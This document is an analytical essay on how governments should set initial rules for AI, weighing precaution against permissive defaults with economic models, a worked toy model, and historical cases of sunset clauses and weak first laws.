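Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued for years that governments should allow innovation by default. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which an innovator must first prove that a product is safe. He objects to precaution mainly because it stops people from learning. Engineers improve a product by finding out how it fails, and many failures appear only in use. A rule written in advance may forbid harmless things and miss harms that nobody expected. The lost improvements are easy to ignore because the improved products were never made.

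Thierer would rely mainly on remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He also doubts that governments would relax a strict rule once they knew more. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. But when agencies don't update rules, weak ones stay in place as well as strict ones, and some of the 68% may not have needed changing.

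Strict rules may also drive work elsewhere. Thierer told a House committee in September 2025 that Europe's approach had "devastated the European digital economy" and that small companies struggled most with the rules. Europe's technology companies also have less venture capital and a market divided by language and national law, so it is hard to tell how much regulation has held them back. If a dangerous project moves to a country with weaker rules, the strict country loses the project's benefits and may still be harmed by it.

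Thierer makes an exception for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He puts autonomous weapons in this group and most AI products outside it. The exception brings him closer to supporters of a strict start than the slogans suggest, but they still disagree about which group the most advanced AI belongs in. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation".

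### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Much of the dispute depends on how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. They find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly.

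Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through use. Suppose, to illustrate his two-period model, that a year of full use brings benefits of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. A government that could learn nothing from use should refuse adoption whenever the chance of harm is above 25%. But if one year of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the next year counts for 90% as much, the government should go ahead even if the chance of harm is as high as about 39%, because it can stop after a year. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is never worthwhile above 25%, though Gans finds that a partial start sometimes is.

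People learn about AI both from laboratory tests and from its use. Tests can show that a model can explain how to make a weapon, but they are much worse at showing what a million users will do with the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* and recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in. A company that privately discovers a danger can still go more slowly than the cap allows, so the regulator benefits from the company's knowledge without having to obtain it. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how little it cares about the harm to others. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon.

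But their regulator can reset the cap whenever it likes. A real one may need a legislature's consent, or may face a lawsuit or a change of government. The proof shows that the regulator would still want to follow the policy, but not that it could.

### A model of the two mistakes

A simple model brings in the difficulty of changing the rule. None of these writers proposed it, and its numbers are invented. The technology is dangerous with probability *p*. A permissive rule for a dangerous technology costs *H* a year, and each year there is a chance *t* that the government tightens it. A strict rule for a harmless technology costs *C* a year in lost benefits, and each year there is a chance *l* that the government loosens it. A mistake with a yearly chance *t* of ending lasts 1/*t* years on average, so the government should start strict if

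*pH*/*t* > (1 − *p*)*C*/*l*

Let *p* be 0.1, *H* 50, *C* 4 and *t* 0.25. The permissive mistake then lasts four years on average and has an expected loss of 20. If *l* is 0.5, the strict mistake lasts two years on average and has an expected loss of 7.2, so the government should start strict, even though the technology is probably harmless. If *l* is 0.1 and the danger is unchanged, the strict mistake lasts ten years and has an expected loss of 36, so the government should start permissive. With these numbers, a strict start is better only if a needless rule would last less than about five and a half years on average.

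A dangerous technology may also cause a one-off loss of 200 as soon as someone uses it without controls, for example if a developer releases weights that terrorists can copy. This would add 20 (0.1 × 200) to the expected loss from the permissive mistake and make a strict start better again.

| Assumptions | Cost of permissive mistake | Cost of strict mistake | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening is easy (*l* = 0.5) | 20 | 7.2 | Strict |
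| Loosening is hard (*l* = 0.1) | 20 | 36 | Permissive |
| Loosening is hard, and a dangerous technology does 200 of permanent harm at once | 40 | 36 | Strict |
| The same, but the permanent harm has only a 5% chance of happening each year | 23.5 | 36 | Permissive |
| The permanent harm happens at once, but a needless strict rule also does 10 of permanent harm | 40 | 45 | Permissive |

Faster tightening does not reduce a permanent loss that happens at once, because the loss comes before the government can react. It helps a great deal if the risk of loss builds up year by year, since the government will probably tighten the rule before the loss occurs. The last row shows why permanent harm from strict rules also matters. If the technology has a 90% chance of being harmless, a small permanent loss from a needless ban counts nine times as much as an equal loss from a dangerous release.

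Relocation weakens the case for a strict start. In the first row, a strict start stops being worthwhile if more than 64% of the dangerous work moves abroad and does as much harm from there.

In the model, *t* and *l* are fixed, but the starting rule can change both. A ban on all use lowers *l* because it stops people from learning through use, which the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar did not do. A permissive rule produces evidence faster, but it also creates companies and customers who will resist tightening, which lowers *t*. If both mistakes last only a year, they cause losses of 5 and 3.6, and the choice of starting rule matters much less.

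A government can also choose different starting rules for different activities. It could be strict about publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, and permissive about offering the same model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw it.

### Do sunset clauses end rules?

A sunset clause is meant to make a strict start safer, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. With a five-year sunset in the model, and *l* kept at 0.1 until then, a needless strict rule lasts about four years on average if legislators always let it end. The cost of the strict mistake then falls from 36 to about 15. But legislators may also fail to renew a rule that people need. A 20% chance of that adds 4 to the expected cost, for a total of about 19, slightly better than the 20 for a permissive start. At 30%, the permissive start is better again.

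The benefit disappears if legislators renew out of habit, and they sometimes do. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and renewed or re-enacted it for more than 25 years before replacing it with a permanent law. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress put sunset clauses on 16 surveillance powers. It made 14 of the powers permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

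Sunset clauses have ended some American safety rules. Congress's 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004. In July 2023 the government lost its power to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the deadline passed.

These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often expiring laws are renewed, but they suggest that the outcome depends on who wants the rule. Police and intelligence agencies wanted their surveillance powers and could lobby for them from inside the government. Organised gun owners wanted the weapons ban to end and only had to prevent a vote. Safety rules for AI would burden a few rich companies, so a sunset clause could end the rules even if they were still needed.

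Permissive rules can have sunset clauses too. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, to protect a young industry. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, even though the industry was no longer young. A temporary ban on state AI laws could also become permanent.

### Other ways to keep a rule correctable

A scheduled review makes officials reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, but outsiders can sue to make it act. It lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, though the next administration asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit. A review is weaker without a right to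 sue, because officials can postpone it or treat it as a formality.

Delegated thresholds let an official or a committee change a number without a new law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example. At first it required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. Scientists report on the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority of countries can then tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. The countries agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996, with later dates for poorer countries. Winter and Bullock want something similar for AI, with definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Delegation also makes loosening easier, so its effect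 depends on who holds the power.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier AI safe and secure, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. Regulators can then demand more or less of companies without changing the text. But principles take more resources to enforce, and a lenient regulator could quietly ask for very little, so the proposal includes close oversight and an urgent effort to build expertise. The proposal depends on regulators being able to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate, even if they can't yet write good detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who doubts their assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

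A trigger tied to evidence changes the rule when a stated event occurs, as an if-then commitment does. It can tighten or loosen the rule. For example, a law could require outside audits once a model passes a test of hacking ability, and end the requirement after a set number of clean audits. The trigger needs a test that gives a clear answer, which Anthropic found hard to provide, and someone other than the model's developer should run the test.

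Requiring companies to explain changes to their safety rules makes it harder to loosen them quietly. But if critics treat every loosening as a betrayal, companies may promise less at the start, as Holden Karnofsky warned. Requiring published reasons for both loosening and tightening reduces that risk somewhat, because companies must give evidence but can still change the rules in either direction.

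### Do weak first laws lead to stronger ones?

The ozone treaty began weak and became strict within five years, but American drug and chemical laws took much longer. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly prohibited mislabelled and adulterated products. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, Congress began requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. The government restricted only a handful of them over the next forty years, and Congress did not substantially strengthen the law until 2016.

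All three laws eventually became stricter, but the model's result depends heavily on how long that takes. If tightening takes four years on average, the loss from the permissive mistake is 20. If it takes forty, as it did for chemicals, the loss is 200, far more than the loss from the strict mistake even when loosening is hard. Evidence that weak laws tend to get stricter is therefore not enough to justify starting with one. California's proposal to strengthen its frontier AI law after one year is encouraging, but it has not been enacted.

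A weak law may also replace a stronger one. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a federal AI law to override state laws. If that law were weak, it would remove the stricter ones, and only Congress could correct the mistake. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed in another way. Its supporters meant its modest targets as a first step, but Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused to accept targets in the second round.

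In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) worry more about quick fixes than weak ones. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that make later changes to their code harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same problem, which they call regulatory debt, when the government stretches laws written for other industries to cover AI. They want Congress to rebuild the regulatory foundations and create a new expert agency. In the model, regulatory debt lowers both *t* and *l*, because each new rule rests on others that nobody wants to change.

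### When a weak standard makes products less safe

A weak rule could do harm even if nobody relies on it politically. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a health company, that adapts it for sale. The developer moves first. Each company pays for any performance and safety it adds, each improvement costs more than the last, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

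In the basic example, the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The regulator then requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.4, which is less than the companies already provide. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement whatever happens, so it can add no safety and leave the specialist to do the work. The developer's profit from safety rises from about 0.19 to 0.2. The specialist adds exactly the required 0.4, so the product is 20% less safe than it was without regulation.

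A higher minimum avoids this. If the regulator requires 0.6, the developer still leaves the work to the specialist, but the product becomes safer. The best result in this example comes from regulating both companies. If the developer must supply 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's total profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Each company wanted the other to invest more but could not trust it to do so without a legal requirement.

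Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak standard backfires in every version of their model with costs of this form, as long as both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. They make the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can measure, that companies obey the law or leave the market, and that customers pay more for safer products. They also assume that the specialist can add to the developer's safety work but never damage it, although they acknowledge that adapting a real model can weaken its safeguards. The main results cover only one developer and one specialist, with no competitors.

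The regulator in the model sets the standard only once, so the model can't show whether a weak law leads to a stronger one. It also doesn't apply well to California's SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety. It is more relevant to proposals that would regulate only the companies that use AI systems, and not the developers. Legislators who can pass only a weak safety standard would do better to apply it to the developer, since in the model a weak standard doesn't backfire when only the developer has to meet it.
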